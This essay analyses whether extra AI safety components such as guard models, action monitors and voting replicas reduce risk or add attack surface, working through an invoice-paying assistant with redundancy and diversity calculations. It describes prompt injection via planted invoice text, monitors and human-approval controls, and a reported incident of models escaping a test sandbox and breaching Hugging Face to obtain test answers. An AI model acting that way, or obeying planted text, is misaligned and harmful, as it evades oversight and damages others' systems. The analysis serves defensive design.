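# Extra AI safety models: reliability gained against attack surface added

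## What do safety designs add to an AI system, and who might attack it?

A large language model produces text, and increasingly takes actions on a computer, by passing its input through billions of learned numbers called weights. Training the weights is expensive, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Even a carefully trained model makes mistakes, and users keep finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developer forbids. Developers therefore often add components, many of them also models, that filter the model's text, check its actions or repeat its work.

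Each component added for safety is also software that reads data, runs on a machine somebody may break into, and has permission to do certain things. An attacker can try to copy it, feed it misleading data or take it over. Adding one can therefore make a system both more reliable and more exposed to attack, and it is rarely obvious beforehand which effect will be larger.

### Guards, monitors and replicas

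A guard model blocks inputs or outputs that it classifies as harmful. A monitor reads another model's proposed actions and can flag or stop them. Researchers call a monitor "trusted" when they think it is too weak to work against its operators, or when they understand it well enough not to worry that it will. Replicas are models or machines that do the same task, so that an operator can compare their answers or use one in place of another.

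According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers increasingly deploy systems that combine a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and other monitors, although attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate. For example, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes an agent in Google's browser that clicks and types on websites for its user. A planning model chooses each step based on what is on the page. As it works, a classifier acts as a guard by checking every page for prompt injection, which is text planted in material a model reads that the model then follows as an instruction. A separate model acts as a monitor. It reviews each proposed action and can veto it, and after repeated vetoes the planner can return control to the user. The agent also tries to pause and get the user's permission before a purchase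 or payment. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) confirms that the design still included the veto and human approval of financial transactions in August 2026.

Developers also use monitors on models that are not available to the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited use by OpenAI staff, a model built for long tasks failed in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, then restored it on a limited basis after adding monitoring of whole sequences of actions, among other changes.

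### An assistant that pays invoices

A small firm might give an AI assistant access to its accounts mailbox. The assistant reads incoming mail, identifies invoices and pays them from the firm's bank account. In the simplest version, a single model reads everything and holds the payment key, the secret code that authorises orders to the bank.

In the guarded version, a guard model reads each message before the assistant does and can withhold it. A monitor checks each payment the assistant proposes and can hold it back. In the voting version, three models read the same invoice and each returns a verdict on the payment. A short conventional program counts the verdicts and sends the order to the bank. A firm could combine the two designs, but treating them separately makes it easier to see what each one adds.

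The firm needs a rule for when components disagree. Suppose an invoice arrives from a known supplier with a new account number, and two of the voting models approve it while one objects. If any objection blocks a payment, the firm doesn't pay. If a majority decides, it pays. If disagreements go to a person, someone in the office phones the supplier. The guarded version blocks a payment on any objection, since the guard or the monitor can stop it alone.

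The rule determines how many models an attacker has to manipulate. If any objection blocks a payment, a fraudster needs all three models to approve, but someone who only wants to stop the firm paying its bills needs just one to object. Under a majority rule, either attacker needs two. Escalation sends doubtful cases to a person who can find out things the models cannot. But that person also gets tired, and an attacker who can make the models disagree constantly may hide a real fraud among false alarms.

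### Measuring the attack surface

A system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can send data to it, take data from it or change it. Manadhata and Wing (2011) proposed a way to measure this in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*. They count three kinds of resource: the pieces of code through which data enters or leaves, the channels that connect the system to the outside, and the stored data that both the system and an outsider can reach. They weight each resource by the damage an attacker could do with it divided by the effort needed to gain use of it. For a piece of code, they use its privilege (what it may read, change or trigger) to estimate the damage, and the access rights an attacker must first acquire to estimate the effort.

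The assistant alone scores badly because its mailbox is an entry point that anyone with the firm's address can reach, and the assistant has the privilege to send money. A guard adds another entry point because it reads the same mail, but it can only withhold messages. The monitor is what Manadhata and Wing call an indirect entry point, since outside text reaches it only after the assistant has processed it. The guarded version therefore has three models instead of one, but its weighted attack surface is much less than three times as large, because neither the guard nor the monitor can make payments. This holds only if the firm limits their privileges. A guard with administrator rights on the mail server would add far more to the attack surface.

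Manadhata and Wing also prove that if engineers change a system only by adding resources, and all else stays equal, the new version allows every attack the old one did and some others, which looks unwelcome for anyone who adds safety components. The proof defines an "attack" as any run of the system in which data passes in or out through one of the counted points, so the theorem counts opportunities for attack and does not measure how many would succeed. Manadhata and Wing warn that a large attack surface does not imply many vulnerabilities.

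A guard can also make attacks harder. If all mail has to pass through it, senders can no longer reach the assistant directly, and a fraudster has to write an email that gets past the guard as well. The estimate of attacker effort leaves this out because it is based only on access rights, and anybody may send an email whether or not a guard reads it first. Applied to AI safeguards, the measure therefore includes the risk a guard adds but misses most of the benefit.

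Measuring attack surface has some practical support as a way to compare similar systems. Michael Howard of Microsoft devised the informal method on which Manadhata and Wing built. He and two colleagues applied it to seven versions of Windows, using twenty features that attackers had often exploited. Windows 2000 had a smaller attack surface than Windows NT, and Windows Server 2003 had the smallest of all, so a newer product is not necessarily more exposed. However, the weights given to the features came from the experts' judgement, and the ranking mostly matched the versions' existing reputations.

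### What an attack can damage

Security engineers classify harm by whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. Smith (2012) traces these categories to a 1975 tutorial by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*.

Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret. In the payment example, the secrets are the models' weights, the payment key and the firm's correspondence, and an attacker who obtains any of them has breached confidentiality. Integrity means that the system does only what it should. Integrity is breached when the assistant pays a fraudster, or when somebody alters a supplier's account number in the firm's records. Availability means that the system works when people need it, so that real suppliers are paid on time.

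A safety component can affect integrity, availability and confidentiality differently. The guard improves integrity whenever it withholds a fraudulent invoice. It reduces availability somewhat, because every false alarm delays a genuine invoice, and an attacker who learns to set off alarms at will could stop the firm from paying anyone. It also reduces confidentiality, though often only slightly, because one more program now reads all the mail, and if an outside company runs the guard, the mail leaves the firm. Anyone who calls the guarded version "safer" is therefore weighing leaked mail against stolen payments, perhaps without noticing.

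### Three attackers

How much an added component helps also depends on who is attacking. A thief wants to copy things, mainly weights and keys, and may get in through a server, a backup or an employee without talking to the assistant or fooling it. If the firm rents its models from a provider, the provider holds the weights and the firm holds only the keys and the mail, so a thief might target either one. A guard that is good at spotting fraudulent invoices does nothing to stop a thief, and may itself have weights worth stealing.

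The second kind of attacker writes text that the models will read, and doesn't need to break in. In the payment example, the attacker only has to email an invoice containing planted text. If the assistant follows that text, the firm's own software makes the transfer with the firm's own key. Parker calls this kind of attack the primary new threat to browsers that act for their users, and lists unwanted financial transactions as one possible result. The planted text can also be in ordinary content such as a customer review. Guards exist largely because of this attacker, but a guard has to read the malicious text to judge it, and text that gets past one model may reach the next. Users who type jailbreaks are also in this group, although in the payment example the user is the firm, which has little reason to defraud itself.

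The last possible attacker is the guarded model itself, which can attack without malice if it pursues its task by means its operators would have forbidden. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had escaped an isolated environment during an internal test of hacking ability. They had then broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to obtain the test's answers. No one had instructed them to do this, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions similar disclosures by Anthropic and Meta. The incident is strong evidence that a model can attack real systems without being told to. It provides little evidence of how well guards would have held, because OpenAI had switched off the classifiers it uses in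 its products so that it could measure the models' full ability.

Manadhata and Wing place the attacker outside the system, but here the attacker may be the assistant, which is part of the system, so their measure needs adjusting. One can treat the monitor as the system and the assistant as part of its surroundings. Every payment proposal is then a direct entry point, and the assistant writes all of them. An outside fraudster can reach the monitor only through what the assistant passes along.

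### Fewer parts or more layers

The 1975 tutorial lists eight design principles, including economy of mechanism, which means keeping the design as small and simple as possible. The tutorial gives a particular reason for applying this principle to protective mechanisms. Normal use does not reveal a mistake that leaves an unwanted way into a system, because ordinary users do not look for improper ways in. Someone has to find the mistake by inspecting the design line by line, which works only if the design is small. A guard model does poorly by this standard because, however modest its job, it consists of a vast number of weights that no reviewer can read through like a program.

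The contrary advice is defence in depth, which Smith defines as building a system with independent layers, so that an attacker has to defeat several of them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes the case for using it in AI. The paper contrasts it with what it calls the unitary model, the search for a single extremely dependable technique, and argues that no known technique is dependable enough. It considers one that fails with a probability of 0.01. If the firm's only protection failed that often, and a thousand fraudulent invoices arrived in a year, the firm would pay about ten of them. Safety measures are therefore pictured as slices of Swiss cheese, which all have holes, and an accident happens only where the holes line up.

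Advocates of simplicity and advocates of layers disagree less than their slogans suggest. Saltzer and Schroeder objected to bulky and complicated machinery, but not to a second approval. Their list also includes separation of privilege, the rule that a lock needing two keys, held by different people or programs, is better than a lock needing one. Advocates of layers need those layers to be independent, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* asks in its subtitle whether AI safety techniques are "independent safety mechanisms or shared failures".

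In practice, software designers have favoured layers of defence over simplicity. Smith writes that economy of mechanism "has been left far behind" in both commercial and free software, and his textbook's list of principles includes defence in depth but omits simplicity. He attributes the change to companies' need to sell improvements, each of which adds complexity. This explains well why software grew, but it does not show that Saltzer and Schroeder were wrong about the risk.

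The two camps differ on whether an attacker must defeat a design's new component in addition to the old ones, or can profit from defeating it alone. Both cases occur in the payment example. To get a false invoice paid, a fraudster has to fool the guard, the assistant and the monitor. But if the guard keeps a copy of every message it has checked, a thief who wants to read the firm's mail only has to break into the guard.

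## When does a redundant component lower risk, and when does it raise it?

Dependability engineers call a system parallel if it fails only when all its redundant components fail, and series if it fails when any one component fails. The firm's guard, assistant and monitor can form a parallel system for integrity and, if each keeps a copy of the mail, also a series system for confidentiality.

Suppose each of three components fails independently with probability 0.1. The probability that all three fail is 0.1³, or 0.001, while the probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9³, or 0.271. A majority vote fails when two or more components fail, which has probability 0.028.

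Security specialists often object to such figures because attacks are deliberate, not random. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, reply that the system's owner doesn't know when an attack will come or whether it will succeed, even if the attacker knows exactly what he is doing. They expect that a probability model can show one design to be better than another over a wide range of values without anyone knowing the true value, though they don't expect it to give precise forecasts.

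### A motor with three wires

Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, make such a comparison for an industrial controller that runs an electric motor. Three sensors measure the motor's position, and each sends its encrypted reading along its own wire to the controller several metres away, where a voter takes the majority reading. Commands travel back to the motor in the same way, so if one of the three channels fails, the other two outvote it. The equipment runs for many years without a change of keys or encryption method, so an attacker can tap a cable briefly and then spend years trying to decrypt the recording.

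An attacker who wants to sabotage the motor has to forge messages on two of the controller's three channels, so the controller is a voted system for integrity. A spy who only wants the readings needs to decrypt one channel, since all three carry nearly the same information. The same hardware is therefore a series system for confidentiality, unless its designers split the secret so that no single channel holds all of it. Adding channels protects the motor better against accidents but gives the spy more channels to try to decrypt.

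Gashi and colleagues leave out one kind of sabotage, in which the attacker forges messages on a single channel and waits for another to fail by accident. They expect routine checks on the readings to expose the forgery before the second channel fails. A firm with three voting models has the same protection only if someone investigates why one model keeps disagreeing with the other two.

### Hidden flaws

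The designer must first decide whether to buy the same encryption product for all three channels or a different one for each. Engineers call such deliberate differences diversity. Gashi and colleagues suppose that some products on the market have a fatal flaw that attackers know about and the designer does not. Someone may have planted the flaw during manufacture, or discovered an accidental one and sold the information. The products look equally good, so the designer picks among them at random. Let q be the fraction of products, or "versions", that have such a flaw.

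If the designer uses the same version in all three channels, the attacker can break either all of them or none. The probability of each kind of breach is q, the same as with a single channel. Replication protects against a broken sensor, but it doesn't lower this probability, because any flaw in the product is in all three copies.

With three versions, a spy succeeds if at least one is flawed, which has probability 1 − (1 − q)³. A saboteur needs at least two flawed versions. The probability of that is 3q²(1 − q) for exactly two plus q³ for all three, which equals 3q² − 2q³. These formulas assume a market with many versions.

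| Versions used across three channels | Confidentiality breach | at q = 0.1 | at q = 0.6 | Integrity breach | at q = 0.1 | at q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | q | 0.100 | 0.600 | q | 0.100 | 0.600 |
| Two | 2q − q² | 0.190 | 0.840 | q | 0.100 | 0.600 |
| Three | 1 − (1 − q)³ | 0.271 | 0.936 | 3q² − 2q³ | 0.028 | 0.648 |

When one version in ten is flawed, using three versions instead of one cuts the risk of sabotage by almost three quarters but nearly triples the risk of spying.

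Using two versions across three channels raises the risk of spying without lowering the risk of sabotage. One version has to serve two channels, which form a majority, so a flaw in that version is enough for sabotage whatever the third channel does. The integrity risk therefore stays at q, while a spy can now exploit a flaw in either version. A firm could end up with this arrangement without knowing it if it rents three voting models from three suppliers and two of the suppliers run the same underlying model.

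Above q = 0.5, using three versions instead of one makes both risks worse. The majority vote usually goes to whichever kind of version, sound or flawed, is more common, so when most versions are flawed, they usually outvote a sound one. At q = 0.6, the chance of sabotage rises from 0.600 to 0.648.

Using different versions works slightly better when there are few to choose from. Suppose there are five versions, of which one is flawed. Three different versions can't include two flawed ones, so sabotage that requires two becomes impossible. A spy who needs only one flawed version has a three in five chance, compared with one in five if the designer had used a single version.

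### When diversity is worth its price

To judge whether diversity is worthwhile, Gashi and colleagues compare expected losses, multiplying the probability of each breach by the damage it would do. It is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss from integrity breaches by more than it increases the expected loss from confidentiality breaches.

Moving from one version to three lowers the integrity risk by q − (3q² − 2q³), which factors into q(1 − q)(1 − 2q). It raises the confidentiality risk by 1 − (1 − q)³ − q, which factors into q(1 − q)(2 − q). The common factor q(1 − q) cancels when one divides the second by the first. Diversity therefore pays when

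loss from an integrity breach ÷ loss from a confidentiality breach > (2 − q) ÷ (1 − 2q).

The right-hand side is about 2 for very small q, 2.4 at q = 0.1 and 4.3 at q = 0.3, and it grows without limit as q approaches 0.5. A designer who thinks sabotage would do ten times as much harm as spying should therefore choose three versions unless more than about 42% of those on the market are flawed, and only needs to know whether q is above or below that figure. A designer who thinks sabotage would do less than twice as much harm should stay with one version, whatever q is.

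The formula is a little too strict for small markets. If three of seven versions are flawed, the exact threshold is 8, while the formula gives 11. This is because once the designer has drawn one flawed version from so small a pool, the next is less likely to be flawed. Gashi and colleagues conclude that most buyers of such controllers who have reason to fear sophisticated attackers should choose diversity, since sabotage can directly cause a costly accident.

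### The same sum for the firm

The voting version of the payment assistant resembles the motor controller. Three models read each invoice, two approvals release a payment, and a thief can read the firm's mail by breaking into any one of them. Suppose a successful fraud would cost the firm £40,000, a leak of its mail would cost £10,000, and q is 0.1. With the same model in all three places, the expected loss is 0.1 × £50,000, or £5,000. With three different models, it is 0.028 × £40,000 plus 0.271 × £10,000, or £3,830. Diversity lowers the expected loss, as the rule predicts for a ratio of 4. A law firm whose clients would sue over a leak might put both losses at £40,000. Replacing three copies of one model with three different models would then raise its expected loss from £8,000 to £11,960.

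Several assumptions that suit encryption products suit language models less well, including the assumption that every version is equally likely to be flawed. A firm would presumably choose the best model first, so its second and third choices are likely to be worse. If the best is flawed with probability 0.05 and the other two with probability 0.2 each, a majority of the three is flawed with probability 0.056, which makes the firm slightly easier to defraud than if it used the best model alone. Its chance of a leak would also rise from 5% to 39%.

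Another assumption is that each channel holds the same secret, so a spy who reads one gains nothing by reading the others. This understates what an attacker can gain from three voting models, which hold the same mail but each have their own weights to steal. With a monitor guarding the assistant, the assumption can instead overstate the gain, because a monitor that sees only proposed payments holds less of the firm's correspondence than the assistant does.

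In the motor controller, an attacker who discovers one key can both read and forge messages. The firm's models have no such single weakness. Planted text that gets a model to approve a false invoice doesn't necessarily give anyone access to the mail it has read, and someone who copies stored mail from a server may be unable to influence the model's verdicts. The chance that a model is open to planted text can therefore differ widely from the chance that it leaks mail. Suppose these are 30% and 2% for each model. Three different models then reduce the risk of fraud by 8.4 percentage points and raise the risk of a leak by 3.9. Diversity would reduce the expected harm even if a leak did twice as much damage as a fraud. Gashi and colleagues' rule is too pessimistic about diversity where models are easy to mislead but hard to break into, and too optimistic where the reverse holds.

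The assumption most likely to fail is that flaws are independent. Littlewood and Strigini report that separately written programs had strongly correlated failures in experiments, although several programs together were still much more reliable on average than one. Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, likewise argue that redundant components rarely fail independently, for instance because they bear the same loads, but that adding one generally still lowers the probability of failure. Language models behave similarly. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested two models that each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions and found that both missed the same 5.2%. If their misses had been independent, the expected overlap would have been 1.1%.

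Correlation does not necessarily change the decision, however. Suppose that in half of all cases the three versions are so alike that they are either all flawed or all sound, and that otherwise they are independent. At q = 0.1, the risk of an integrity breach is then 0.064 instead of 0.028, which halves the benefit of diversity. The risk of a confidentiality breach is 0.186 instead of 0.271, which halves the risk that diversity adds. The threshold therefore stays at 2.4. Shared flaws of this all-or-nothing kind make the choice of design matter less. In the extreme case, *AgentCity* (2026) warns, a single compromised model that serves every replica drives the correlation between them towards 1. The firm then faces the same risks as it would with one version in all three channels.

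The value of q also depends on who is attacking and how hard they have looked for what the safeguards have in common, so the firm cannot look it up as a constant. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that the dependability models assume a fixed, if unknown, mix of demands on the system, while an opponent who can see what the safeguards share will choose demands that exploit it.

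### An attacker with a limited budget

In the hidden-flaw scenario, the attacker learns every channel's flaws without effort. Gashi and colleagues get a quite different result when the attacker has to work for each success. This attacker knows of no fatal flaw but has found a way to narrow down the possible keys, and tries the remaining ones one at a time on recorded messages. The designer can give all three channels the same key or give each its own.

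Let s be the share of the possible keys that the attacker can try. If there is only one key, the attacker finds it with probability s and can then both spy and sabotage. If there are three channels with separate keys, the attacker has the best chance of finding at least one key by making every attempt on the same channel, because each wrong key ruled out improves the odds of the next attempt on that channel but not on the others. The chance of reading at least one channel is therefore still s. If s = 0.1, dividing the attempts equally among the three channels would lower that chance slightly, to 0.097.

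Sabotage requires the attacker to find two keys within the total limit on attempts. When s is less than 1, the probability of this is about s²/2. At s = 0.1 this is 0.005, compared with 0.1 for a shared key. Using three different keys therefore makes sabotage twenty times less likely without making spying any easier, so the designer faces no trade-off.

The two scenarios differ in how much effort an attacker needs to try an extra channel. An attacker who already knows which products are flawed can check a third channel with no extra effort, so each new product is another chance to get in. With a fixed budget, however, the attacker must divert resources from the first two channels to attack the third. Adding components therefore does not always increase exposure, even when it adds places to attack.

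Different keys help most against an attacker who will accept a small chance of success. To get a 2% chance of sabotage, the attacker needs ten times as much effort with different keys as with a shared one. A 20% chance takes about three times as much effort, and certainty takes only twice as much. So different keys add a lot of protection when the encryption is already fairly strong, but very little when it is weak.

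Gashi and colleagues caution that their result concerns only the effort of searching for keys, and that three cables may still be easier to tap than one. They also note that the result assumes finding the first key does not help in finding the second.

Both scenarios have counterparts in the payment example. A thief with a small team who wants the firm's mail must choose which of three suppliers to break into, because time spent on one can't be spent on the others. A third supplier therefore adds little to the thief's chances if all three are equally well defended. A fraudster who sends planted text is closer to the attacker in the hidden-flaws scenario. All three voting models read the same invoice, so the fraudster can test them all with one email.

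### False alarms

Some attackers want to stop the system rather than get something through it or out of it. Gashi and colleagues extend their reasoning to protection systems in which any one channel can shut down a plant. An attacker has to control every channel to prevent a shutdown but only one to cause a needless shutdown. The firm has the same weakness if any one model's objection blocks a payment. With three models and q = 0.1, an attacker has a 0.001 chance of controlling all of them and a 0.271 chance of controlling at least one, which is enough to stop the firm paying its bills.

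Innocent mistakes follow the same pattern. Yang notes that a set of checks misses a dangerous action only if every check misses it, but raises a false alarm if any check does. Suppose each of three checks wrongly flags 2% of genuine invoices. If their errors are independent, a genuine invoice passes all three with probability 0.98³, or 0.941, so together they stop 5.9%. The firm would have to look into about 59 of every thousand genuine invoices, compared with 20 if it used one check.

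A majority rule gives different results. The table below assumes that each check misses 10% of fraudulent invoices, wrongly flags 2% of genuine ones, and errs independently of the others.

| Rule | Fraudulent invoices paid | Genuine invoices stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 10% | 2% |
| Three checks, any objection blocks | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Three checks, majority decides | 2.8% | 0.1% |

Under a majority rule, the firm does better than with a single check in both respects. Letting any objection block a payment stops far more fraud but requires 59 phone calls instead of one. Which rule is better depends on how many fraudulent invoices arrive. If the firm receives a thousand invoices a year, and one is fraudulent for every thousand genuine ones, the stricter rule prevents one extra fraud in about 37 years and adds about 58 phone calls a year. A firm that fraudsters target every week has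 a stronger case for the stricter rule.

When checks make the same mistakes, their false alarms overlap and the total is smaller. Three checks that each wrongly reject 2% of genuine invoices can together stop as few as 2%, if they always reject the same ones, or as many as 6%, if they never do. In Yang's measurements, three Claude models each judged the same 379 legitimate actions by software agents and raised 16, 4 and 18 false alarms. A system that blocked on any objection would have stopped between 18 and 38 of those actions, or between 5% and 10%. One model's false alarms also went from 6 to 76 between two rounds that recorded the same model version but differed in how the test was run.

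The upper limit holds only if the checks do not affect one another. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around an older open model and gave it 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones, which makes them unusually easy to mistake for harmful. Tested one at a time, the safeguards refused 60 different prompts between them. If their refusals had been independent, the total would have been 81. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the seven safeguards change what the model receives. One changes its instructions, and the other replaces the prompt with several altered copies and takes a vote on the answers, so together they produced refusals that neither caused separately. When components alter the input to later components, the firm would have to measure the assembled system, because no formula based on the separate rates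 gives a safe upper bound.

Designers can reduce false alarms by letting fewer components block requests on their own. *CivicShield* (2026) proposes a seven-layer defence for government chatbots and estimates that the layers would wrongly refuse 7.8% of citizens' questions if each could block on its own, a rate it calls unacceptable. In the revised design, three of the layers only add to a risk score. The estimate then falls below 3%, assuming that 30% of the questions those three layers flag end up blocked. Both estimates are calculated from published error rates, not measured. The change presumably also lets through some harmful requests that a single layer would have caught, since a flag from just one of those three layers is no longer enough to block a request.

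### A component that can subvert the rest

All these calculations are based on the assumption that an attacker who controls one channel controls only that channel. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate the importance of this assumption with the internet's root name servers, 13 sets of machines that tell computers where to begin looking up an address. The service survives as long as one set works, so against fire or hardware failure at a single site, the servers form a parallel system with 13 components. Guessing a separate password for each server takes an attacker 13 times the effort of guessing one, but if all the servers have the same hidden way in, attacking all 13 takes little more effort than attacking one.

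Their last case is the most serious for the firm. An attacker might break into one server and use it to quietly corrupt the others. The servers then form a series system for integrity as well as confidentiality, and each added server increases the risk to both. The survey *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (2025) describes the same danger in systems of several language models, where each model is a possible entry point and one compromised model can set off failures across the network.

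This could happen in the voting version of the assistant if the models shared a file of notes about suppliers. A model under an attacker's control could write in the file that a supplier had changed its bank account, and the two uncompromised models would approve the false invoice based on that note. At q = 0.1, the probability of an integrity breach would then be 0.271, almost three times the probability with one model and nearly ten times the probability given by the voting formula.

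Often only some compromises spread. The political scientist Scott Sagan considered such a case in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which asks whether more guards make nuclear sites safer. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints his illustration from aviation. A second jet engine can keep an aircraft flying if the first stops, but it can also explode or catch fire and destroy the first. Sagan assumes, for the sake of argument, that 40% of engine failures take the other engines with them. If failures are rare, two engines then carry about 0.8 times the risk of one, because there are twice as many engines to fail but only 40% of failures are fatal. Three engines carry about 1.2 times the risk of one, so two is the safest number. According to Sagan, Boeing used an analysis of this kind when it gave the 777 two engines rather than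 three or more.

The same reasoning gives a limit for the three voting models. Let c be the fraction of compromises that spread from one model to the whole set. At q = 0.1, the probability of an integrity breach is 0.028 + 0.243c, which is lower than a single model's 0.1 only while c is below about 0.3. This limit is about a third for very small q and falls as q rises. Isolating the models from one another can therefore reduce risk more than adding another model or finding one with slightly fewer flaws. Models that can only return a verdict have few ways to compromise each other.

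The program that counts the verdicts holds the payment key, so an attacker who controls it can ignore the vote. It is in series with the voting models, which means the arrangement fails if either the vote or the program fails. Gashi and colleagues leave the corresponding part of the motor controller out of their calculations. If the models' votes fail with probability 0.028, the whole arrangement beats a single model with a 0.1 chance of failure only if an attacker has less than about a 0.07 chance of controlling the counting program. A short conventional program should easily meet that standard, but a language model doing the same job might not.

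### More guards, more possible traitors

Sagan wrote mainly about human guards at nuclear sites. Any guard hired might be working for the attackers, and one traitor could defeat all the rest, as a burning engine can bring down an aircraft. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted this point but doubted that it settled how many guards to hire. No public data showed how strong this or Sagan's other effects were, and Bunn showed that the best number of guards depends heavily on the strength assumed. He used the example of another of Sagan's effects, that guards slacken when they can rely on colleagues. Under Sagan's assumptions, this makes a force of six guards worthless. If each extra guard instead lowers the others' effectiveness by only 5%, the force quickly becomes almost fully effective as guards are added and remains so well beyond 15 guards.

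Bunn did warn that a site under pressure to hire quickly may check applicants' backgrounds less thoroughly. The chance that any given guard is a traitor, q, then rises with the number of guards. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a site that keeps hiring guards while its capacity to supervise them stays the same. Security improved at first but began to fall before it reached the level the managers wanted. They responded by hiring more guards, which lowered security further. The simulation uses assumed relationships rather than records from real sites, so it shows that such a spiral is possible but not how common it is. A firm that adds suppliers of AI models faster than it can examine them takes the same kind of risk.

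Bunn also observes that a larger guard force can forbid anyone to be alone where a single traitor could cause a catastrophe, whereas a small one may not have enough people to put two on every critical task. People who handle nuclear weapons routinely follow such a rule, and in Russia the guards of nuclear weapons work in threes. The rule turns a series system into one that fails only if two or three people conspire. The voting version of the payment assistant applies the same rule to models.

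## Do different models miss different attacks?

A second approver helps only if it catches something the first one missed. If both overlook the same fraudulent invoices, the firm pays for the second without gaining any protection. Most of the calculations so far assumed that components err independently. Researchers have begun to test this assumption for AI safeguards and have found that it mostly does not hold.

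### How shared difficulty makes guards fail together

Littlewood and Strigini begin with one particular attack. Detector A has some chance of missing it, and so does detector B. If the description of the attack is detailed enough, one can treat the two misses as independent and multiply the chances. But the firm doesn't know which attack will arrive next, so it needs the average over all possible attacks, and the average of a product usually differs from the product of the averages. Statisticians call the difference the covariance:

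chance that both miss = (A's miss rate × B's miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive if A and B tend to miss the same attacks, zero if their misses are unrelated, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

Suppose half of all fraudulent invoices change a real supplier's bank details, and the other half bill the firm for goods nobody ordered. The firm's first guard misses 1% of the bank-detail frauds and 20% of the others, or 10.5% overall. The table compares three candidates for a second guard, each with the same overall miss rate.

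| Second guard | Misses, bank-detail frauds | Misses, unordered goods | Frauds that both guards miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weakness as the first | 1% | 20% | 2.0% |
| No particular weakness | 10.5% | 10.5% | 1.1% |
| Opposite weakness | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |

If both guards have the same weakness, each one's miss rate is 9.5 percentage points above its average for one kind of fraud and 9.5 points below it for the other. The covariance is then 0.095², or about 0.009. Adding this to the 0.011 expected under independence nearly doubles the chance that both guards miss. If they have opposite weaknesses, the covariance is −0.009, which cancels most of the 0.011.

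The two guards in the top row miss the same frauds because one kind of fraud is harder to spot. They need not share any flaw, and could come from different companies and use different code and data. Eckhardt and Lee made this argument about software. If two programs come out of the same development process, the inputs that are hard for one are on average equally hard for the other, so the covariance equals the variance of the difficulty, which can't be negative. Such pairs therefore do no better on average than independent ones, and they do worse unless every input is equally hard.

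Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs that come from different processes. Inputs that are hard for one process may be easy for the other, so the covariance can be negative.

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways of pursuing diversity, and the firm could apply each to its guards. The first is "separation", such as buying two models from suppliers that share no staff or servers. At best, this makes the guards' misses independent. The second is "forced diversity", which makes the guards work differently, for example by replacing one with a program that checks each account number against a stored list. This can make the covariance negative, although there is no clear guide to how much it will help. The third is "tailored diversity". If the firm already knows which frauds its model tends to miss, it can look for a second check that is especially strong against those, which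 could in theory reduce joint misses to zero.

The covariance can matter more than the rest of the formula. Littlewood and Strigini report that in some software experiments it was much larger than the product of the failure rates.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

The best-known evidence against independent failures is an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986. Working from the same specification and without communicating, 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random test cases, the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The same team later traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, especially in certain geometric calculations.

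Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the programmers. They used the original specification and 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed 200 screening tests and then ran on a million more test cases. At least two programs failed on the same case in 429 of the million, whereas about 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently.

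Many of these failures had the same cause. Parts of the specification required the program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The correct test uses the smallest circle that contains the points, but many of the programs used the circle that passes through all three. The two circles are often the same, so the mistake is easy to miss, but when the points lie almost in a line, the circle through all three is much larger. Using different programming languages did not prevent the mistake, which appeared in all three languages.

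Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took the majority answer on each test case. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. These averages slightly overstate the benefit of voting, because one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures and voting is good at overruling an outlier. But the firm has the same problem if it can't tell in advance which of its models is bad. No group of three failed more than 419 times, while the worst single program failed 10,469 times.

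In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest-style programming problems, in five languages and with three prompt styles. The researchers left out problems that nearly every program solved or nearly every program failed, which are little help in measuring diversity. They also discarded programs that failed a few basic tests.

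The programs that remained were fully correct 88% of the time on average. A majority vote among three raised this to 90%, and among five to 91%. Nogueira and colleagues calculated how much voting would have gained if the programs had failed independently. Voting achieved 43% of that gain with three programs and 44% with five, so independent failures would have brought groups of five to roughly 95%. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Changing the programming language made much less difference than changing the model, and changing the prompt made almost none.

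Failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. This is a bad sign for security because attackers have good reason to look for unusual inputs.

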